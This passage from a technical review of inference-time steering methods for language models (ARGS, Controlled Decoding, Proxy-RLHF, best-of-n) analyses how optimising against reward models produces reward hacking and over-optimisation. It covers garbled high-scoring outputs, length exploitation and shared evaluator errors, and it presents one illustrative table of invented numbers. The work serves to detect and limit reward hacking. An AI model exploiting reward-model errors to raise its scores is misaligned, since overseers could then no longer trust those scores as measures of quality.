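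Zhu and colleagues take the small differences within each column as evidence that the controller learns quickly from little data. At p_t = 0.01, for instance, the score after 1,000 prompts is already higher than the final score. But the table is also consistent with p_t determining most of the reward and training adding little. Scoring an untrained controller at each value of p_t would distinguish between these explanations, but the table starts at 500 prompts.

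The first column is probably flat for a simpler reason. At p_t = 0.1, the controller often has to accept, so the output should stay close to the base model's. The paper's reward distributions are consistent with this, since they rise clearly above the base model's only once p_t is down to 0.01. Plotting the rejection rate would confirm it directly.

At p_t = 0.0001, the final score is the best in the table, but the score moves erratically during training. It falls by 1.05 between 500 and 1,000 prompts, rises by 1.23, and falls again by 1.17. The choice of test prompts can't explain swings of that size. Every checkpoint answered the same 1,899 prompts, and even if rewards had a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the average would be only 0.11. The controller's behaviour was therefore changing from one checkpoint to the next. The final score beats the best early checkpoint by 0.36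 and the final score at p_t = 0.001 by 0.26, but both leads are small compared with the swings. With one run per setting, it is unclear whether either lead would appear again in a second run.

A bigger concern is the text itself. Zhu and colleagues warn that the two settings with the highest rewards, p_t values of 0.001 and 0.0001, can produce irregular outputs. Their appendix includes a response generated at p_t = 0.0001 to a question about Joe Biden banning the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The response begins with a readable opinion, then drifts into misspelled words and ends by repeating "Digital Security in Digital" many times. The reward model gave it −1.93, about one point above the average of −2.92 for that setting.

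That comparison needs care because every answer to this question may score high. The right reference would be the base model's answer to the same question, which the appendix does not include. Still, the example shows that a response can degenerate badly without getting an unusually low score. With an accuracy of only 62.03%, this reward model offered little protection against such text. The paper also does not report how often irregular outputs occurred. A repetition curve for each value of p_t would have shown whether the printed response was a rare accident or whether such responses contributed to the high average.

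Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each system with the base model.

| System | GPT-4 win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| Proxy-RLHF | 63.24% |
| RLHF (retraining the whole model by reinforcement learning) | 61.24% |
| DPO (fine-tuning the whole model directly on preference pairs) | 42.65% |

Best-of-n with 32 samples did better than all three. Proxy-RLHF's lead over RLHF is small. Even if GPT-4 judged all 1,899 test prompts, a 2-point gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors, assuming the two win rates are independent. The results better support the conclusion that a controller with well under 1% of the trainable parameters performed about as well as full retraining.

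The paper does not state which value of p_t produced the 63.24% win rate. If it was 0.01, the win rate describes a system with an average reward near −6.7, and nothing outside the reward model supports the much higher rewards at looser settings. If it was 0.0001, GPT-4 preferred the system despite occasional garbled text, which would support the reward curve. A win rate for each value of p_t would settle the question and show whether GPT-4's preference rises with the reward.

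### Add-ons trained by regression

The value function in Controlled Decoding learns by regression, so its training curve shows squared error. A falling error means its predictions about existing text are improving, but it doesn't show whether the add-on generates better text.

Most of the fall in a value function's error can come from learning information that is useless for steering. Suppose rewards have a total variance of 10, with 9 from differences between prompts and 1 from differences between responses to the same prompt. A value function that starts by predicting the overall average has a squared error of 10. If it learns only the average reward for each prompt, the error drops by 90%, to 1. But it then gives every candidate token for a prompt the same score, so steering with it leaves the base model's output unchanged.

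The training target can make the curve look even better than it should. In the CD-Q variant, 127 of the 128 targets for a 128-token response come from the network being trained. A network that predicted the same number everywhere would have no error at those 127 positions, regardless of the response's reward.

Wang and colleagues trained value functions of this kind, and in several runs they got no useful improvement. They used Llama3-8B-Instruct as the base model and trained the value function on 10,000 HH-RLHF prompts, each with ten of the model's own responses scored by Skywork-Llama, a public reward model. On 1,000 test prompts, the average reward fell quickly as the reward strength increased, and it dropped noticeably even at low strengths. They then rescored the same responses with another public reward model, UltraRM, and trained the value function again. The output was more stable,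 but the best reward strength raised the average reward by only 0.06, which they consider indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data did not help, nor did trying other learning rates and network designs.

The reward model was probably not at fault. ARGS, which applies Skywork-Llama directly to candidate tokens, raised the average reward of the same Llama model on HH-RLHF from −0.24 to 1.87. Controlled Decoding does not always fail either, since it raised the average for Qwen3-8B from 2.76 to 3.09 with the same kind of value function. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama's responses to the training prompts may have differed too much from its responses to the test prompts for the value function to generalise. They left the Llama runs out of their main results table and described them in an appendix, so a reader of the table alone would see only the settings where Controlled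 Decoding worked.

A better companion curve for regression training measures error within each prompt. The developer takes several partial responses to one held-out prompt, has the base model finish each one many times, and checks whether the value function predicts higher rewards for the partial responses whose completions earn more on average. A network that has learned only how difficult each prompt is will do no better than chance. Even if the network passes this check, the average reward of the steered output needs its own curve, because steering moves the text away from what the base model would write.

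### A controller that sets temperature and top-p

*Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a controller for summarisation. The controller is a two-layer network that, before each token, sets the sampling temperature (higher values make unlikely tokens more likely) between 0.2 and 1.2 and the nucleus threshold between 0.8 and 1.0. The base models were Granite-3.3 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion. Each training run used only 100 prompts.

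The reward is a formula instead of a learned model. Half of its weight goes to ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. The other half rewards suitable length and coverage of important words, and penalises repetition and unfinished endings. The experiment therefore tests how well reinforcement learning can raise this score, and does not directly measure human preferences.

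The paper plots one smoothed reward curve, for Granite on the WikiHow dataset. It rises steadily, and Bhardwaj and colleagues call it proof of learning. Their results table gives the change in average reward between the first and last checkpoints for six combinations of model and dataset. Reward rose in four and fell in two, by 4% for Granite on arXiv papers and by 44% for Qwen on WikiHow.

The Qwen result is odd because the finished controller still scored 0.204, against 0.140 for a fixed temperature of 0.3 and 0.114 for greedy decoding. If the last checkpoint also scored about 0.204, the first must have scored about 0.36, so a controller with little training would have beaten both baselines easily. This may be noise, given the small number of prompts. The starting settings may also have been good already. A new network with outputs near zero would choose a temperature of about 0.7 and a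 nucleus threshold of about 0.9, in the middle of the permitted ranges, and neither baseline uses settings like these. Adding a fixed temperature of 0.7 or an untrained controller as a baseline would show how much of the gain comes from learning.

For Granite on arXiv papers, the researchers also trained controllers on altered versions of the reward.

| Reward used for training and scoring | Change during training | Controller | Fixed temperature | Greedy |
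|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | +15% | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.158 |
| ROUGE-L, length and repetition | −5% | 0.448 | 0.400 | 0.335 |
| Full reward without coverage | +25% | 0.349 | 0.275 | 0.219 |
| Full reward, softer repetition penalty | +7% | 0.503 | 0.462 | 0.431 |
| Full reward, sigmoid scaling | −4% | 0.382 | 0.323 | 0.302 |
| Full reward | −4% | 0.353 | 0.275 | 0.220 |

Across the six runs, the direction of the training curve was a poor guide to whether the add-on beat a simple baseline. In the ROUGE-only run, reward rose by 15% during training, but the finished controller did no better than a fixed temperature. In the run with the full reward, reward ended slightly below where it began, yet the controller beat the fixed temperature by 0.078.

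When the reward was only ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference, the controller could not improve on a fixed temperature. Its lead under the full reward therefore probably came mostly from length, repetition, coverage and complete endings. Logging each part of the reward as its own curve would show directly whether it did.

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that word overlap alone cannot capture the quality of a summary. They may well be right, but these runs don't test that, because each row of the table uses a different scoring formula. Greedy decoding scores 0.220 under the full reward and 0.431 with a softer repetition penalty, even though the penalty doesn't change its output. Finding out which reward produces the best summaries would require a common test, such as having people compare all six controllers' summaries of the same papers.

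## Finding the point where more reward means worse text

Every add-on has a setting that controls how strongly it optimizes for reward. In ARGS the setting is w, in best-of-n it is the number of samples, and for a controller trained by reinforcement learning it is the length of training. Raising the setting from zero usually improves the text at first. Beyond some point the reward score keeps rising while the text gets worse, and the reward curve alone does not show where that point is.

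### Why high scores attract errors

A reward model's score can be treated as a response's true quality plus an error. A response with a very high score is probably good, but it probably also has an error in its favour. Choosing the highest-scoring responses therefore also selects for large positive errors, even if the errors average zero over everything the base model writes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

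Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 responses will have a reward about 3.5 above average, but half of that gain is better quality and half is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in general, the share of the gain that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

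This effect makes the improvement look larger than it is, but it can't make the text worse, because half of every further gain in reward is still real. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the score climbs. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. As selection moves towards such text, the link between score and quality weakens and can reverse.

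### Over-optimisation and over-steering

| Reward as strength increases | Independently measured quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steering is still helping |
| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation |
| Falls | Falls | Over-steering |
| Falls | Rises | Noise, or a judge with different standards from the reward model |

Over-steering is easier to catch because the reward curve itself turns down. Over-optimisation looks like success on the same curve.

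Weighting the reward more heavily can lower the final reward of a token-level decoder, because the decoder compares only a few candidates for the next token at each step. At high strength it almost ignores the base model and picks whichever token scores best at that moment, and the finished text can be so incoherent that even the reward model gives it a low score. Best-of-n can still over-optimise, but it can't over-steer in this sense, because drawing extra samples never lowers the highest score in the batch.

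When reward falls at low strength, there is usually another cause, such as the poor value function in Wang and colleagues' Controlled Decoding runs on Llama. Degenerate text can also score above average, as one garbled Proxy-RLHF response did.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because they have to judge new text at every setting. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, kept 10% for validation, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model, whose score is by definition the true reward in this experiment.

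They found that two simple formulas fit the true reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the base model's average true reward to zero. Then

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is different from the one that weights the KL divergence penalty in the steering objective. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier peak.

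With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 2, where the true reward is 1 and the KL divergence is 4. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about 147 samples.

| Samples, n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

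Sixteen samples give 90% of the best possible gain, and reaching the full gain takes nine times as many. By d = 3, which takes about 22,000 samples, the gain has lost a quarter of its peak value. A developer using best-of-n with these constants would be more likely to waste computation than to make the text much worse.

The reinforcement learning formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, or a KL divergence of about 7.4. The decline after the peak is gentler than for best-of-n, since going 50% past the best d loses 11% of the peak gain instead of 25%. Gao and colleagues warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

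The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the new results well when the experiment was then run with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so true reward peaked later. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same data instead of one did not change the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

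Two of the results limit how useful KL divergence is as a safeguard. First, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the true reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty like the one in MARA can therefore limit an add-on's KL divergence, but it doesn't reduce the reward model's errors. Second, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 10 may be well past the peak for one add-on and well short of it for another.

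The gold model is a convenient but imperfect substitute for people. Two reward models may share errors, so the gold score could miss some of the damage. The experiment also can't detect cases where the labels differ from what people want.

### How much steering the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clean rule for its effect on α and β. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, they argue that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

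√min(log M, K)

The log M part follows from their model, in which each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of those responses is relevant to the user's prompt, the system can at best pick the top one out of about 2pM. The expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution grows like √(2 log m), so the gain grows very slowly with data. Separately, a system with KL divergence K can't raise the average reward by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits, and both hold even when the labels are noisy.

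The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They tested each trained model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

With the 0.6-billion-parameter models and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out √M and M but barely distinguish √log M from log M, and with noisy labels log M fit the smallest models slightly better. √log M is more clearly the better fit for the larger models. The 97% to 99% fit given in the abstract matches the noiseless runs. With about a third of the labels flipped, the fit was between 94.7% and 96.3%.

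It's also unclear how much of the gain came from having more comparisons, because Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

The biggest difference between the new law and the 2022 formulas is that the new law predicts no decline. Once K passes the limit set by the data, the gain levels off. This is partly because the new law describes the best gain any system could achieve, not what happens to a system that optimises too far. The theory's positive result also assumes an ideal reward model, which gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Such a model scores unfamiliar responses as average, so optimising against it never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models, however, can be confidently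 wrong about unfamiliar text. The new fits relate peak reward to the amount of data, so they don't contradict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL limit near log(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons and p is a simplified measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. For best-of-n, this gives n ≈ 2.7 × pM. With 100,000 comparisons, the recommended n is about 270 if p is 0.001 and about 270,000 if p is 1. Developers don't know p, so they can't use the rule to choose n in practice. The rule does suggest that a developer who collects ten times as much data can steer only slightly more strongly.

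### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call the best setting the hacking threshold. Beyond it, true reward is lower even though the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep rising. They study methods that draw several complete responses and choose one by score. These include best-of-n; soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward); and best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples.

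Their theory replaces each reward with its percentile among the base model's responses, which makes the rewards uniform between 0 and 1. It also assumes that raising the setting steadily shifts probability towards higher percentiles, as in best-of-n. Under these conditions, they claim in their main theorem that as the setting increases, true reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Reward hacking is only one of these four cases, although the theorem's title calls it inevitable.

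The theorem is too strong as printed because it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of reward are good, those above the 99.9th are also good, and all others are bad. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 95% at n = 3,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Best-of-n does have a single peak if average quality first rises and then falls as the reward percentile increases. That is a reasonable guess about many reward models, but developers should check it by testing a wide range of settings.

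The tuning method HedgeTune starts with responses that each have a reward-model score and a true score, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge. It converts the reward-model scores to percentiles, then finds the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true score. It doesn't need new text for each setting, because the percentiles determine how often each response would be chosen.

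For example, suppose average quality at percentile u is u − 0.5u²⁰. Quality rises until about the 89th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the top. The expected quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20). This is 0.48 at n = 1, peaks at 0.75 at n = 8 and falls to 0.57 at n = 100, so HedgeTune would choose n = 8.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 44-million-parameter reward models and a larger reward model as the true standard. When over-optimisation occurred, the method found the peak for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and a well-chosen λ let soft best-of-n reach the peak without the later decline. In some runs, the small reward model's scores conflicted with the standard throughout, and the best choice was to leave the base model unsteered. The method doesn't transfer directly to ARGS, which can generate text that the base model might never produce, so testing ARGS requires new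 responses at each strength.

Sriraman and Block's analysis of best-of-n shows the same trade-off from another angle. Let ε be the share of base-model pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. They compare best-of-n with any better system and bound how far its win rate can fall short, up to a constant factor, by

n × ε × log(1/ε) + a coverage term

The first term measures the harm from over-optimisation, which grows with n. The second, the coverage term, shrinks as n grows, and is large when the better system's responses are too rare for the base model to produce within n samples. The proof that best-of-n achieves a win rate within a logarithmic factor of the best possible depends on choosing n to balance the two terms. The result does not hold in general for average true reward, but it does when that reward only records whether an answer is right or wrong, because average reward and win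 rate then agree.

The guarantee is informative only for very accurate reward models. If the model ranks 30% of pairs wrongly, the first term is 1.4 at n = 4, before the constant factor, but a win rate can't fall short by more than 1 anyway. If the model ranks 0.1% wrongly, the first term is 0.11 at n = 16.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. It returns a random response from a fixed top fraction instead of always returning the top one. For example, it might draw 1,600 responses and pick at random from the best 100. Its bound on over-optimisation then depends on the fraction, one sixteenth, and not on the number of responses drawn. The developer still has to tune the fraction.

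### A sweep of ARGS, with and without caps

Wang and colleagues directly measured the effect of reward strength in ARGS, a token-level add-on. They ran it on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At each strength, the system answered 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with those of the unsteered base model.

There was no sign of over-optimisation at a strength of 0.5. As the strength increased further, the average reward rose, but the win–tie rate fell below 40%. The base model's answer therefore won outright more than 60% of the time, which is too large a margin to be due to chance with 300 comparisons. A developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen one of the worst settings.

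Wang and colleagues then capped the reward of each candidate token, treating any reward above the cap as equal to it. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward and raised the win–tie rate at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, they saw no over-optimisation even at high strength.

Suppose one candidate token has a base log-probability of −0.5 and a reward of 3, and another has −4 and 6. At a strength of 2, their totals without a cap are 5.5 and 8, so the decoder picks the less likely token. Capping rewards at 5 makes the totals 5.5 and 6, which doesn't change the choice. Capping them at 2 makes the totals 3.5 and 0, so the decoder picks the likelier token. Both rewards now exceed the cap and count equally, so the base model's probabilities determine the choice.

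Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the cap. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, no response can become more than exp(B × strength) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most B × strength. But this bound is for a single choice. Applied to each of 128 tokens, with a cap of 2 and a strength of 2, it allows a total KL divergence of 512, which is no real restriction, so the experiment is better evidence for the cap.

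Caps also discard information, because an acceptable candidate and an excellent one can receive the same score. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, capping reduced the average reward of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the base model's 2.95. It made little difference for ARGS, which averaged 3.26 without a cap and 3.29 with one.

Their own alternative is a smooth S-shaped curve that maps rewards to a fixed range. They set its midpoint separately for each prompt so that the steepest part separates better responses from worse ones. On the same dataset, this raised average reward to 3.37 for Controlled Decoding and 3.40 for ARGS. Across their tests, GPT-4 rated the shaped versions at least as good as the originals in 66.83% of comparisons. The shaped versions therefore won more often than they lost, unless more than about 34% of comparisons were ties.

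### Length as an exploited feature

Length is one of the easiest features for an add-on to exploit. If longer answers in the training pairs tend to be better because they contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Steering then produces longer answers with no more information. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments in the same setting, optimised models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

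A simplified example shows how this can produce the rise and fall in quality. Suppose the base model's responses vary independently in content and length, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward model scores content plus half of length. People value content but dislike unusual lengths, so the value to them is content minus length squared. If both features are normally distributed, the ideal steered distribution from the shared target gives these changes:

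| Reward strength | Gain in reward | Increase in length | Gain in value to people | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 2.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The reward rises linearly with strength. Content improves at every strength, but by a strength of 4 the extra length cancels out the benefit.

Even a reward model's weak bias toward length matters under strong selection, though its effect in best-of-n can be modest. In Wu's 2026 experiment, the correlation between reward and length was 0.16. If both were normally distributed, choosing the highest-reward response out of 100 would increase length by about 0.4 standard deviations. A token-level decoder could increase length much more, because it isn't limited to responses the base model would plausibly write.

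An add-on can run into this problem without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) studies language models trained with DPO, which fine-tunes directly on preference pairs. The paper shows that such a model's token probabilities encode a reward for each token, so searching for text the model finds likely also means searching for high reward. Beam search, which keeps and extends several promising partial responses, improved meaningfully on the DPO model's ordinary output. The number of partial responses therefore acts like a reward strength, and a developer who increases it should watch length just as closely.

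A plot of average length against strength will usually show the problem, unless a tight length limit hides it. To check whether a gain comes only from length, a developer can sample extra responses from the base model, pick ones as long as the steered responses, and have people compare the two sets. If people no longer prefer the steered text, length probably explains the gain.

### Choosing the strength

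The way to find a safe setting is to run the finished system at a range of strengths and measure quality separately from reward:

1. Set aside prompts for tuning, and choose strengths from zero to well past the expected best.
2. Generate responses at each strength, keeping everything else the same.
3. Record average reward, KL divergence, length and repetition.
4. Have a judge that played no part in the steering, ideally people, compare the responses with the base model's.
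5. Plot reward and independent quality against KL divergence, and choose the strength from the quality curve.

For best-of-n, the developer calculates the KL divergence from the formula. For a token-level add-on that samples, the developer sums log(steered probability / base probability) over the tokens of each steered response, then averages these sums over responses. A greedy decoder gives its chosen token a probability of 1, so its KL divergence is minus the log of the base model's probability for the response.

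The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results. Ties count as half a win.

| Strength | KL divergence | Average reward | Win rate against base model | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 50% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 56% | 94 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 3.1 | 58% | 103 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 3.5 | 52% | 121 |
| 2.0 | 30 | 3.7 | 41% | 150 |
| 3.0 | 60 | 2.9 | 22% | 128 |

A developer who relied on the reward curve would choose a setting of 2.0, where people prefer the base model. Over-optimisation begins somewhere after 1.0, and by 3.0 the system is over-steered. The win rate is highest at 1.0, but with 300 comparisons per setting the standard error is about 3 points, so 0.5 may be just as good. The 0.5 setting is the safer choice because it gets most of the gain with a third of the KL divergence and almost no extra length.

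The developer then needs to retest the winning setting on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy win rates tends to be an overestimate. If five settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would be about 3 points too high. The developer also has to repeat the sweep whenever the base model or the reward model changes, even if only to a new checkpoint.

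## Checking the gain with evaluators that did not guide the decoding

When the same reward model guides an add-on and scores its output, a higher average score shows that the add-on found text the model scores highly, but not that people would prefer that text. The model's errors influence which text the decoder produces, and the same errors then raise that text's score. Adding more test prompts only measures this circular result more precisely.

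The gain measured by the reward model that guided decoding is still a fair basic check on the search and an easy way to rule out settings. Wang and colleagues let ARGS consider 20 candidate tokens at each step instead of 10, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. The time per response rose from 29.5 to 54.7 seconds, while the average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.20. That is reason enough to stay with 10 candidates, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses the same score to claim better alignment.

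### How shared errors inflate a gain

A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the guide's. Suppose again that a reward is true quality plus an error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that steering raises the guide's reward by 2. Half of that gain is quality, so the text has really improved by 1. For a second judge that scores quality on the same scale,

measured gain = guide's gain × (variance of quality + covariance of the two errors) / (variance of quality + variance of the guide's error)

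The true gain is 1, but the guide measures 2. If the second judge's errors are unrelated to the guide's, their covariance is 0 and the second judge measures 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, it measures 1.5.

If a noisy evaluator's errors are unrelated to those of the reward model that guided the decoding, its estimate of the gain is right on average, and scoring more prompts reduces the noise. More prompts don't correct shared errors, so even an accurate evaluator will overstate the gain if it makes the same mistakes as the reward model.

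Random noise in the guiding reward also does less harm than a consistent bias. Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward that guided ARGS, then scored the output with the clean reward. The average score fell from 3.23 to 3.14 on HH-RLHF and rose from 3.26 to 3.31 on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The decoder can't systematically exploit this noise because it doesn't favour any type of text, but it can exploit a reward model that overrates confident or long-winded answers.

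The table lists possible judges from least to most independent of the guide.

| Judge | What differs from the guide | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with another random seed | Chance events in training | Base model, labels and prompts |
| Reward model with other preference data | Labels, and perhaps the labellers | Leanings of the base model |
| Reward model with another base model and other data | Labels and pretraining | Habits common to labellers and to web text |
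| Language-model judge | Also the way it reaches a verdict | Errors common to language models, and a taste for certain styles |
| Human raters | Everything about the mechanism | Habits that raters share with the original labellers |

The order is approximate, because a language-model judge from the same family as the guiding reward model's base model could be less independent than a reward model from another family.

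### Seeds, data and base models

In *Helping or Herding?*, an early study of shared errors from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per size. These models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on helpfulness dialogues averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

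The differences appeared when each reward model picked the best of n responses and the others scored its picks. Models from the same pretraining run as the picker scored them significantly higher than models from other runs did, and larger models did not close the gap. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best. An evaluator that differs from the guiding reward model only in its fine-tuning seed is therefore a weak check.

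Eisenstein and colleagues also combined five reward models into an ensemble. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single models. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because all the members had learned similar errors. Summarisers still wrote too little when rewarded for factual accuracy and too much when rewarded for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Reward models can therefore agree and still be wrong, as in one example where every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

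An evaluator trained on separate preference data is a stronger check, but it still shares pretraining with the reward model that guided the decoding. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on non-overlapping parts of a preference dataset. They used one to train a language model and the other to evaluate it. Both scores improved, but they diverged as the language model moved away from its starting point. Because the two reward models shared their pretraining data, the gap may have understated how much the first one overestimated the improvement.

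A reward model's scores depend partly on its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading public reward models, some based on Llama and others on Gemma, Google's family of open models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower.

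One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version still gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the token probabilities of the underlying language models. The split persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary responses, so the effect on everyday judging could be small. Even so, the result is a good reason to choose a judge from a different model family, although that judge will have biases of its own.

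Language-model judges are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. On one leaderboard's data, every pair of models agreed more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. It was also higher when both models were accurate, so a stronger judge is not necessarily more independent. The study counted wrong answers, and its results may not apply to judgements of helpfulness.

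### A judge with ten times the data

Berdoz and colleagues tested alignment-aware decoding (AAD) with evaluators that were partly separate from the signal guiding the decoding. At each step, AAD picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during preference training, ignoring tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

For four preference datasets, the researchers kept 10% of the pairs for evaluation and trained an "oracle" reward model on the other 90%. They trained the language model behind AAD on only a tenth of that training split, and did the same for the "picker", the reward model that chose between two responses in the best-of-2 baseline. The oracle then scored every system's output. On UltraFeedback, the extra data made the oracle 6.7 points more accurate than the picker.

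This design protects the judge from errors caused by having little data. If the small subset happens to contain several bad labels on medical questions, AAD may learn from them, but the oracle has many other pairs to outweigh them. The design doesn't remove errors that run through the whole dataset, because the small subset is part of the large one and the labels come from the same source. A bias toward long answers in the labels, for example, would affect both the add-on and its judge.

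For two more datasets, Skywork and Nectar, Berdoz and colleagues used public reward models as oracles and took the test prompts from AlpacaEval. The oracles had not trained on those prompts, but each was trained on the same preference dataset as the add-on it judged. More independent evidence comes from GPT-4's evaluations and from a human study of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork data.

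| Baseline | Baseline's average oracle reward | AAD's win rate: oracle | AAD's win rate: GPT-4 | AAD's win rate: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, before preference training | 7.93 | 74% | 77% | 71.7% |
| Greedy, after preference training | 8.45 | 72% | 76% | 58.7% |
| Best-of-2 | 9.04 | 74% | 75% | 73.5% |
| EFT, a related token-level method | 10.03 | 68% | 73% | 70.8% |

AAD itself averaged 13.71. All three kinds of judge preferred it to every baseline, which is much stronger evidence than the oracle's score alone.

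However, the oracle and the human evaluators ranked the baselines differently. The oracle scored best-of-2 above greedy decoding from the same preference-trained model. In ratings calculated from the human choices, greedy decoding came second of the five systems and best-of-2 came last. The picker and the oracle may have made the same mistakes because they learned from the same source. Or people may have disliked the randomly sampled text that best-of-2 chose from.

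Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. Forty people made 502 judgements. Five systems form ten pairings, so an even spread would give about 50 judgements per pairing and a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 58.7% result would then run from about 45% to 72%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference.

### One reward model guiding, another judging

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct cross-check in an appendix to their work on reward shaping. They compared the original reward with their S-shaped version, using one public reward model to guide the decoding and a different one to score the output.

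| Guiding reward model | Judging reward model | Add-on | Original reward | Shaped reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | ARGS | 3.20 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | Controlled Decoding | −0.97 | −0.66 | 0.31 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | ARGS | −4.58 | −4.52 | 0.06 |

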